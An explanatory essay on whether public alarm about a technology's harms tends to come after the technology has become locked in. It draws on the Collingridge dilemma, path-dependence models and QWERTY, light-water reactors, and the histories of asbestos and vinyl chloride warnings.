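# The Lag Between Technological Lock-in and Public Alarm

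## The dates being compared and the problem behind them

Technological lock-in occurs when replacing or restricting a technology has become very expensive or difficult, though not always impossible. Public alarm is concern about a technology's harms that has spread beyond a few experts and appears in news coverage, polls, protests or legislative hearings. Either can come years after a product goes on sale. The question is whether the public usually becomes alarmed only after a technology has become hard to change.

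If public alarm tends to come after lock-in, then democracies usually begin to restrain harmful products (people complain, newspapers report, legislators act) when every remedy is expensive. If it doesn't, slow regulation needs some other explanation, such as industry resistance or the lack of an affordable product or practice that does the same job. Anecdotes support both possibilities. Deciding between them requires dates for lock-in and alarm, which need definitions because the best-known theory of the subject leaves them vague.

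### The Collingridge dilemma

That theory comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began with for avoiding a technology's harms: someone must know that the technology does or will do harm, and it must still be possible to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify restrictions. By the time the effects are plain, other technologies and whole ways of life depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

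Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in gasoline, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. Seventy years later these effects were well known, but the car had become very hard to change. Collingridge called the first problem the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn".

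Croy notes that Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument, and supplies one:

- Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or they try to control it by reacting to consequences as they unfold.
- Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
- Late reaction fails because the technology has grown rigid.
- So the attempt at control fails either way.

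The argument is valid, but whether it is sound depends on how often prediction has been hopeless and rigidity decisive in the past.

The political theorist Langdon Winner raised the same worry, also in 1980. He wrote that people have the most choice about a tool when they first introduce it, and that this choice disappears once equipment, investment and habit have formed around it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes this passage to explain why early legislative hearings on AI are of interest. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, finds the same idea in a 1963 essay by the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who thought that the time when it is too early to ask questions about a technology merges into the time when it is too late.

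Writers on AI still use the Collingridge dilemma. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies it to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but do little about the dilemma's prediction horn, because legislators still would not know what to forbid. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the EU's AI Act as an answer to the dilemma and point out that Collingridge thought it could be overcome.

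### Keeping technologies correctable

Collingridge had little hope that forecasting would improve. He thought people make decisions about new technologies under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. So he worked on the control side of the dilemma and advised people to choose technologies that stay easy to change. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense.

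In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) recover details of this advice that most later writers skip. Collingridge defined "control cost" as the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He looked for these signs in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Many small units make it easier to change course than a few giant ones, but they lose some economies of scale.

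He also described a trap, the "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity in case it does. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. A smaller or more varied system then seems riskier, even though the extra capacity caused part of the growth.

Most later work has instead tried to improve early anticipation. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) gives "responsible innovation" as an example of this approach, and places Collingridge with thinkers who favoured small steps and trial and error. Anticipation can fix attention on thrilling but unlikely scenarios, which matters for public alarm. Van de Poel's example is "grey goo", in which self-replicating nanorobots consume all the matter on the planet. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two similar solutions,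 flexible regulation or early prediction of the futures a technology might bring, and argues for prediction.

Collingridge admitted that correctability costs money, and Croy bases an objection on this. No developer can spend everything on finding and fixing errors, so someone has to decide how much to spend. That decision requires an estimate of how frequent and how bad the errors will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how outside events will affect it.

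That answer is partly right. An engineer can see that a plant will take many years to build, and will be useless for anything else, before anyone knows what might go wrong with it. But this only ranks the options by flexibility, and Croy seems right about what the more flexible one is worth. The exchange is also useful for questions of timing. Observers can track a technology's reversal cost (the money, disruption and political effort it would take to replace or restrict it at a given date) even while its harms remain unclear.

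Croy also doubts that knowledge about a technology is always either too limited or too late. Nobody in 1990 could predict all the effects of the electric car, but people could predict far more about it than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car.

### What later critics change

Genus and Stirling find that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments. In the usual account, late control fails because change has become expensive. Genus and Stirling add that power matters too, because the people a technology harms often have no say over it, while the firms and experts attached to it can shield it from scrutiny. Collingridge saw part of this. He wrote about dogmatic experts and about competitors who rush to develop one option and stop considering others, but he never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party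 or how such people could gain influence. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small, reversible steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require fast, broad change.

A date of lock-in reflects both the money already sunk into a technology and the strength of the interests behind it. Reversing a technology takes political effort, and public alarm can reduce the effort needed. Lock-in and public alarm are therefore not independent, and a technology that looked immovable in one year may look less so after a scandal.

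*The Social Control of Technology* drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, uses the decades of regulation since then to reject the extreme reading of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. A new technology does not always bring unknown harms. For example, a new engine still burns fuel and emits gases whose effects chemists understand. Advocates of controlling such pollutants often lose the first dispute or two, but they tend to win later. Little was known about rare accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation, but there were relatively few facilities to supervise, and engineers could build in several layers of safety.

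According to the article, the hard cases are those in which scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. One example is Arie Haagen-Smit's discovery in the 1950s that car exhaust produced the smog of Los Angeles. The article's prediction is that a newly found mechanism will be a better predictor of delay than a new technology. Its verdict of success is explicitly conditional, because catching up late is good enough only where nature can recover and the damage involves no sudden collapse.

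Nordmann objects to any search for a "right moment" to intervene. People would have to know enough about remote outcomes in the present, and he regards the wish for such a moment as a conceit about designing the future. His objection doesn't apply to measuring past lags, since both dates have already happened, but it is harder to avoid when forecasting from those lags.

Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, a plainer defect that Liebert and Schmidt (2010) mention only in a note to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. Without clearer definitions, almost any history fits the dilemma.

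### Five dates

Five dates give "early" and "late" a fixed meaning.

| Date | What it marks | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Market launch | First sale or general release to ordinary users | Company records, advertisements, trade press |
| First warning | First credible, documented claim by a qualified person or body that the technology does serious harm | A dated paper, letter, report or testimony |
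| Lock-in | The technology has become very costly to replace or restrict | Share of users, sunk investment, dependent infrastructure, price of substitutes |
| Public alarm | Concern has spread well beyond experts | News counts, polls, protests, legislative hearings |
| First binding rule | First enforceable law or regulation that restricts the technology | Statutes, official gazettes, enforcement records |

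The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) provides a precedent for dating first warnings. The agency asked experts on a range of hazards to identify when early warnings came and what use anyone made of them. It dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and a similar warning about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. It concedes that some may see earlier clues about CFCs. Any such date marks the earliest warning that historians have found so far, and further searching can only push it back. Hindsight is also a danger, so the agency wanted conclusions to rest on "the spirit of the times". By the same test, a warning was credible only if informed people of the day had reason to take it seriously.

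A first warning can come long before public alarm, so treating the two as the same event would date the public's reaction far too early. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks* they had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda.

Lock-in is the hardest of the five to date because dependence builds up gradually through investment, infrastructure and habit, so a range of years is more accurate than a single year. The evidence for lock-in must also be independent of whether regulation succeeded. If a historian infers lock-in from the failure of an attempt at regulation, every failed attempt comes after lock-in by definition, and the comparison proves nothing.

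### The alarm lag

The alarm lag is a subtraction:

**alarm lag = date of public alarm − date of lock-in**

Suppose a technology goes on sale in year 0 and reaches lock-in in year 15. If public alarm comes in year 25, the lag is 25 − 15 = +10, so the public became alarmed ten years after the technology became very hard to change. If alarm comes in year 8, the lag is 8 − 15 = −7, so the public became alarmed while change was still fairly easy. Even then, nobody may have acted during the seven years before lock-in, and the first binding rule might arrive in year 30 in both cases.

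Uncertainty in either date makes the lag uncertain too. If lock-in falls between years 12 and 18 and alarm between years 23 and 27, the lag is between +5 and +15 years, so alarm came after lock-in. If alarm instead falls between years 14 and 17, the lag is between −4 and +5 years, and we can't tell which came first.

A positive lag can have several causes, and the date of the first warning helps to tell them apart. If the first warning in the invented case came in year 20, nobody knew of the harm until the technology was already entrenched, which is the dilemma as Collingridge described it. If the warning came in year 3, somebody knew of the harm for twelve years while the technology was still practical to change, so the delay must have come from neglect, doubt or resistance. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's first study and its sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings*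 (2013), are "false negatives" of this general kind, in which warnings existed but no preventive action followed. They show that ignorance is often only part of the problem, but not how common the pattern is, since the editors mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real.

The alarm lag cannot be calculated for a technology that frightens people but never spreads, because it has no date of lock-in, or for one that everybody depends on but nobody yet fears, because it has no date of alarm. Leaving out the first group would bias the record towards late alarm, since the public worried about those technologies in good time.

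### Why one technology has several lags

Collingridge's car example lumps together air pollution, leaded fuel, resource use and social change. People noticed these at different times, and undoing them takes different measures. Removing lead from gasoline, for example, is a much smaller job than removing cars from a city. Each harm therefore needs its own date of alarm and, because some are harder to undo than others, often its own date of lock-in.

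*Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how Rachel Carson, in the early 1960s, publicised that certain fat-soluble organic compounds build up in living things and harm wildlife. About thirty years later, Theo Colborn and colleagues found that some of the same compounds disrupt the hormone system at much lower concentrations. Measuring a single lag for these chemicals would mean ignoring one of the two discoveries.

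The lag can also differ between countries. In the hypothetical example, lock-in comes in year 15 and alarm in year 25, a lag of +10. If a neighbouring country adopts the same technology later, it might not reach lock-in until year 22. If news of the harm spreads there immediately, alarm still comes in year 25, so the neighbour's lag is +3 and it has seven fewer years of dependence to undo.

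## How a technology becomes hard to reverse

The date of lock-in depends on how hard a technology is to reverse. That difficulty has several sources, which build up and fade at different speeds. For example, a machine commits its owner until it wears out, while a railway gauge can stay in use long after the rails and wheels built to fit it have been replaced.

### Sources of lock-in

Sunk capital is the simplest reason a technology becomes hard to reverse. Suppose an old machine costs 60 a year to run, while a better one would cost 40 a year to run and 30 a year to pay for. The owner keeps the old machine because 60 is less than 70, even if nobody starting afresh would buy it. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain later ones, Puffert calls this the most trivial kind of persistence, since it lasts only as long as the equipment does.

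The benefits of learning and scale can outlast any one machine. As more people use a technology, engineers correct its faults and factories make it more cheaply, so each new buyer gets a better product for less money. A rival that nobody buys misses these improvements. The economist W. Brian Arthur gives hydroelectric power as one exception, because it becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out (*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, 1983).

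A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. In the 1980s, video shops stocked more films for the more popular type of recorder, which gave new buyers a reason to choose it too. Similarly, people join the social media service their friends already use. It is then hard for any one person to leave, even if everybody would gladly leave together.

Infrastructure is also hard to reverse because its parts must fit each other. The engineer George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, although most engineers have preferred a broader one. The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. Spain and France have different gauges,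 and Puffert reports that the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has kept them different. Streets and road networks similarly make it hard to move away from cars.

Habits and skills make it harder to switch technologies, because people who have learned one way of working must put up with being slow at another. Company accounts seldom show this loss of speed.

Laws, and the groups that benefit from them, can keep a technology in use after it stops making economic sense. British railways hauled coal in small, badly braked wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, cited by Puffert, calculated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have been small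 until most of the old wagons had gone, so no railway could profit by starting to replace them. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

A law can also settle a standard on purpose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of the Gauge Act of 1846, which decided Britain's "gauge war". Even so, the Great Western Railway kept its own gauge until 1892.

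### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur wanted to know how small accidents could decide which of two competing technologies wins. He issued his model as a working paper in 1983. It took six years and 14 rewrites to reach a journal, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote it.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single, permanent choice. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Each buyer picks whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment, and every adoption raises the payoff of that technology for later buyers.

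In the following run, each buyer gets 10 from their favourite technology or 8 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier adoption of the one they choose.

| Buyer | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
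| 7 | S | 13 | 11 | A | 5 |
| 8 | S | 14 | 11 | A | 6 |

Buyer 6 would have preferred B, but three R-types in a row have made A the better choice, so buyer 6 and everyone after choose A. If the same eight people buy in the order S, R, S, S, S, R, R, R, seven choose B and one chooses A, although nobody's tastes have changed and neither technology is better.

The lead needed for lock-in follows from the payoffs:

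**critical lead = strength of preference ÷ gain per adoption**

The critical lead here is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and lock-in occurs once the lead exceeds that. In the published version of 1989, each adoption adds only 0.1, so the critical lead is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. Before lock-in, the lead moves up or down by one at random, as in a series of coin tosses. An observer who knows all the payoffs can be sure that one technology will eventually take the whole market, but can't tell which.

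The cost of reversal also rises in the model as sales continue. After buyer 6, an S-type gets 13 from A and 11 from B, so a subsidy of just over 2 would bring that buyer back to B. After buyer 8 the gap is 4, and it grows by 1 with every further sale. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies, which work in ordinary markets, have no effect after lock-in, while a very large subsidy may drive out the leader and lock in its rival.

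All this depends on returns that keep rising. If there is nothing more to learn and payoffs level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur also assumed that buyers don't think about future adoptions and that nobody owns or promotes either technology, and his critics focused on these assumptions.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival machines soon appeared with no typebars to jam and arguably better layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

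David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill elsewhere. As retraining typists became more expensive and changing a machine's keys became cheaper, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

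David thought the market had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a 1940s US Navy experiment with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. The experiment suggested that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) gives the reported gain as about 74%. Dvorak was hardly neutral, since according to the same source he was by then a Navy commander whose job was to find ways to speed up production. In 1956 the US government considered Dvorak's keyboard again and within months decided to keep QWERTY.

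Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert reports that the studies they trusted found a 2 to 6% advantage for Dvorak, and he cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate of about 10%. Both figures are far below the Navy's. Puffert accepts that switching would not pay, but says that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. David's account depends on whether early typists learned from manufacturers, who could have taught any layout, or from independent schools that taught QWERTY.

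Five years later, Liebowitz and Margolis made a broader argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They pointed out that lock-in may do no harm, or may be a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. In their view, a market has failed only if someone knew of a better option and could have brought it about for less than it was worth. They expected such cases to be rare because anyone who knows of a better option can make money from it.

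In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to the first buyers and B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. Arthur's buyers all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could pay the first buyers to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Across a hundred buyers, the payoffs in Arthur's table add up to 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B (Liebowitz and Margolis print a higher figure for B), so B's owner can afford the larger subsidy.

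This is a good argument about products whose faults harm their users. It is much weaker for pollution or road deaths, because many of the people who would gain from a change are neither buyers nor sellers and have no easy way to pay for it. The dispute is also about whether lock-in is inefficient, while the date of lock-in depends only on how hard change has become. QWERTY could be very hard to replace even if it were the best keyboard ever designed.

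### A reactor design fixed early

Nuclear power shows how early an industry can settle on a design. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) traces the dominance of this "light-water" design to the US Navy, which chose it for submarines and funded its intensive development. By the time a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start over other designs.

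In 1954, engineers did not know whether the light-water reactor was the best choice for power stations. Cowan cites a summary of cost studies from that year that put one light-water design at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder reactor at 6.5 and a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. The engineer who compiled the figures thought the gap between the cheapest and most expensive designs might be within the margin of error.

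General Electric and Westinghouse offered nuclear plants at a fixed price and bore any overruns, and US utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Each completed plant made the next more attractive by lowering its cost. Cowan cites an estimate that the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12% and the second by a further 4%. But utilities were ordering reactors much larger than any with a year's operating record. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

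Government money helped too. Federal law covers part of the industry's liability for accidents. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports an estimate that by 2005 this cover had been worth at least as much as the government's total research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, though it describes the estimate as highly uncertain.

Cowan says light water is considered inferior, and operating records up to 1987 did favour reactors that used heavy water. Liebowitz and Margolis object to comparisons of this general kind, because nobody can know how good a neglected technology would have become with the same investment. There is better evidence for when light water became locked in than for whether it was the wrong choice. A history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, dates the last sale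 of the rival gas-graphite design to 1967. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water reactor remained as potential competition. Light water therefore became locked in roughly between the mid-1960s and 1975.

### Dating lock-in

For many technologies the easiest figures to find are counts of users. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few people remain to be won over. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

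**s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))**

Here s is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year t, t₀ is the year in which half have adopted, and k sets the speed. Dividing the users by those still to come gives s / (1 − s) = e^(k(t − t₀)). That ratio is 1/9 when 10% have adopted and 9 when 90% have, so it must multiply by 81 in between. The time this takes is

**ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k**

If adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of k = 0.4 a year, a technology takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. At k = 0.8, it takes about five and a half years. If a technology became locked in when half of its eventual users had it, a country with k = 0.4 would have about five and a half years to act after adoption reached 10% of that total.

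It is hard to tell how far adoption has progressed because nobody knows in advance how many users a technology will eventually have. Ten million users are 10% of the eventual total if adoption stops at 100 million, but 50% if it stops at 20 million.

A more serious problem is that no particular market share marks lock-in. In Arthur's published version, A wins for good at 80 adoptions to 59, with only 58% of the market. Light-water reactors had beaten most of their rivals while the large plants were still on order. By contrast, Liebowitz and Margolis recount that Sony's Betamax video recorder had nearly the whole US home market for almost two years, but VHS was outselling it within months of launching there in 1977. Few households owned a recorder of either kind, so few would have had to replace one to switch from Betamax. Even a product in every home may be easy to change if its makers can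 replace one ingredient without customers noticing.

The difficulty of reversing a technology is the better measure because it includes what people would have to replace, relearn or renegotiate. This difficulty can also fall. The British coal wagons became much easier to scrap once a single owner controlled both the mines and the railways, and a cheap substitute can also make a technology easier to abandon.

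The cost of reversing a technology is hard to estimate. For the Dvorak keyboard, one reading of the evidence is that retraining would pay for itself in ten days, and another is that it never would. Conversion costs and benefits also fall on different people, and political effort has no price. Most historical cases have only an occasional figure, such as the one for Spain's railways, rather than a series of estimates.

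A workable date for lock-in has to come from indirect signs. One of the best is when makers of the alternatives give up. The leading manufacturers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905, which fits David's lock-in date of the mid-1890s, give or take a decade. This sign is useful because it doesn't depend on how later attempts at regulation turned out, and the same is true of long-term orders, specialised training and the disappearance of rival suppliers.

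### Removal, redesign and restriction

A technology that nobody can remove may still be easy to alter. Typewriter makers kept the QWERTY layout while they replaced the mechanism that had led to it. Railways kept Stephenson's gauge and now run trains on it at 300 kilometres an hour. Reactor designs, by contrast, are hard to change, but a country can stop ordering new plants without first finding a better design.

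Another option is to restrict particular uses. In *The missing link in nanomaterials governance*, Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009) studied materials made of extremely small particles, which pass through long chains of manufacturers into very different products. Work on one form of titanium dioxide, for instance, began with solar cells and branched into chemical sensors and displays. The researchers argue that directing such a material from the laboratory is almost hopeless, but that governments can still influence how it is used near the end of the chain, through building regulations or public purchases of renewable energy.

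Each remedy therefore needs its own lock-in date. Suppose that removing a technology becomes very expensive in year 15, but redesigning it stays affordable until year 30. If the public becomes alarmed in year 25, it is ten years late for removal (an alarm lag of +10 years) but still has five years to get a safer design (a lag of −5).

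## How warnings of harm become public alarm

The public can be slow to worry about a technology because nobody has discovered the harm, or because the people who discovered it haven't convinced anyone else. The evidence delay is the time from a technology's launch to the first warning. The alarm delay is the time from that warning to public alarm. Adding the two and subtracting the time the technology took to become locked in gives the alarm lag:

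**alarm lag = evidence delay + alarm delay − time from launch to lock-in**

In the earlier example, lock-in came in year 15 and alarm in year 25, a lag of +10 years. If the first warning came in year 20, the evidence delay was 20 years and the alarm delay was 5 (20 + 5 − 15 = 10). If it came in year 3, the delays were 3 and 22 years (3 + 22 − 15 = 10). Better safety testing might have shortened the 20-year evidence delay, but it would have done little to shorten the 22-year alarm delay.

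### Asbestos and its three diseases

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and fire. Mining of chrysotile, or "white" asbestos, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the warnings back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Other women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910, and nobody refuted the warnings or acted on them.

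In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. By 1918, however, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

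A proper survey of asbestos workers came only in 1930, when two British inspectors examined 363 of them. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those with less than four years. The inspectors probably underestimated the problem, because they saw only people still well enough to work. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations the next year, but brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

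Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Sustained media coverage in Britain and the United States began in 1964, which is a reasonable date for public alarm. The two delays, in years, are very different for the three diseases:

| Disease | First warning | Evidence delay (from 1879) | Alarm delay (to 1964) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 19 | 66 |
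| Lung cancer | 1932 | 53 | 32 |
| Mesothelioma | 1960 | 81 | 4 |

The date for mesothelioma is debatable, since doctors in the 1940s had already noticed cases among people exposed to asbestos. But the study published in 1960 was the first to make a strong case. It found that 45 of 47 patients from South Africa's asbestos mining areas had been exposed to the mineral, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. A later London study found patients who had never worked with asbestos but had lived within half a mile of a factory. Alarm may have followed so quickly because the danger no longer seemed confined to factory workers.

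### Why the evidence came late

The main reason the evidence came late was latency, the time between exposure and disease. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40 years. A few months of exposure could be enough to cause mesothelioma. One London surgeon died at 47 of mesothelioma caused by damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the hospital where he had trained. Gee and Greenberg reproduce a forecast in which British mesothelioma deaths peak 50 to 60 years after the country's asbestos imports did.

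Latency also makes it hard to tell whether a safety measure has worked. Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1935. Any worker who develops lung cancer in 1950 probably breathed the old dust, so the owner can say the problem is in the past. By 1960 some workers have spent 25 years in the cleaner air, but the factory has changed its ventilation again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna". At a conference in New York in 1964, researchers presented a study of a British factory as evidence that its dust controls might have eliminated the hazard.

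Most studies had also examined the factories that made asbestos products rather than the builders and insulation workers who used them, often in far dustier conditions. When a manufacturer refused to let the New York doctor Irving Selikoff see its records, he used a trade union's instead. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their rate of lung cancer was seven times normal.

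As more people smoked, it also became harder to blame asbestos for any particular case of lung cancer. Asbestos alone raised the risk of the disease about fivefold and smoking alone about tenfold, but together they raised it more than fiftyfold. Germany had begun compensating asbestos workers with lung cancer in 1943, when the disease was much less common. Britain did not begin until the 1980s, and then paid only those who also had asbestosis.

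Companies weakened the evidence of harm. In 1953 the British asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with 20 years' exposure to asbestos had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, and published the result in 1955 despite the directors' attempts to suppress it.

Talc often occurs in the same rock as asbestos. In 1977 the medical journal *The Lancet* published an unsigned commentary opposing compulsory tests for asbestos in cosmetic talc. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering such tests but eventually left testing to cosmetics companies. *The Lancet* retracted the commentary on 25 March 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *The Lancet retracts half-century-old unsigned commentary on talc for undisclosed industry ties*, the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz had identified the writer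 as Francis Roe, a cancer researcher and paid consultant to the talc producer Johnson & Johnson. Roe had sent Johnson & Johnson an advance copy and said he had taken account of the company's two points.

The correspondence is good evidence of a hidden conflict of interest but much weaker evidence that the commentary changed policy, because it shows how Roe wrote the piece, not why the FDA made its decision. Both historians testify for people suing talc companies, and Johnson & Johnson calls the retraction a product of "underhanded litigation tactics". Still, this was not an isolated case. Rosner (2026) compares it with an unsigned journal editorial from the 1920s that defended leaded gasoline. The FDA proposed compulsory testing of talc in 2024 and withdrew the proposal in November 2025.

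### From alarm to a ban

British television did much to turn evidence about asbestos into rules. Programmes in 1971 and 1975 on conditions at a Yorkshire asbestos plant helped bring about an official inquiry, which reported in 1979. The government carried out the inquiry's recommendations only after another documentary in 1982, about a 47-year-old woman who had developed mesothelioma after working at the same plant for a few months. Doll was among those who criticised the film as unscientific and emotional, but it prompted ministers to act on scientific evidence that was at least three years old.

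Many countries began to ban asbestos in the 1970s, and at least 67 had done so by 2020, some with narrow exemptions, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* The United States took longer. Its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but a federal court largely struck it down two years later. The court found that the agency had not supported the ban with substantial evidence, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *EPA Announces Ban on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2024).

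Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still known to enter the country, according to the agency's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024). The ban came 126 years after Deane's report. Americans had been removing asbestos from schools and hospitals since the 1970s, so ignorance can't explain the final decades of delay. Scientific American blames industry resistance and a political mood hostile to regulation.

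### Why vinyl chloride was different

Governments acted much faster on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. On 22 January 1974 the American company B.F. Goodrich told the government that it was investigating the deaths from angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, of three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, held a hearing on 15 February. On 5 April it cut the permitted level in workplace air from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50, and a few months later to 1.

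The response looks slower when measured from the earlier warnings. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues note in *Vinyl chloride* that in 1949 Soviet scientists reported liver inflammation in 15 of 48 exposed workers. Ten years later a toxicologist at Dow Chemical told another company that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Company doctors found a painful bone disease among PVC workers in the 1960s, and their employers kept it quiet. In 1972 manufacturers learned that the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni had found cancer in animals breathing 250 ppm, half the permitted level. They had signed an agreement to keep his findings secret, and they didn't mention the results when they met US officials in July 1973.

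So the alarm delay for liver damage was about 25 years, and only the last step was quick, partly because the cancer was so rare. Angiosarcoma of the liver killed about two dozen Americans a year in a population of just over 200 million. At that rate, a group of 500 workers would have about 0.00035 deaths in six years. The Louisville plant, which had several hundred workers, turned out to have had four between 1968 and 1973, more than ten thousand times as many. A handful of deaths made the connection plain, whereas Doll had needed a statistical comparison with the general population to show a tenfold increase in lung cancer. Charlie Clutterbuck, who campaigned on the issue in Britain, doubts that anyone would know about the danger even today if vinyl chloride had caused lung cancer instead.

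Harm is much easier to dispute when the disease is common. A study the industry commissioned found that vinyl workers died at 75% of the rate expected for American men. But employed men are healthier on average than men in general, and the study had missed about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. When another investigator, Joseph Wagoner, traced more of them, he found 57% more cancer deaths than expected.

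Timing also mattered, because OSHA and the EPA were new, unions were campaigning on workplace hazards, and the press was interested in toxic chemicals. Maltoni's animal results supported the evidence from Louisville once he could present them in public.

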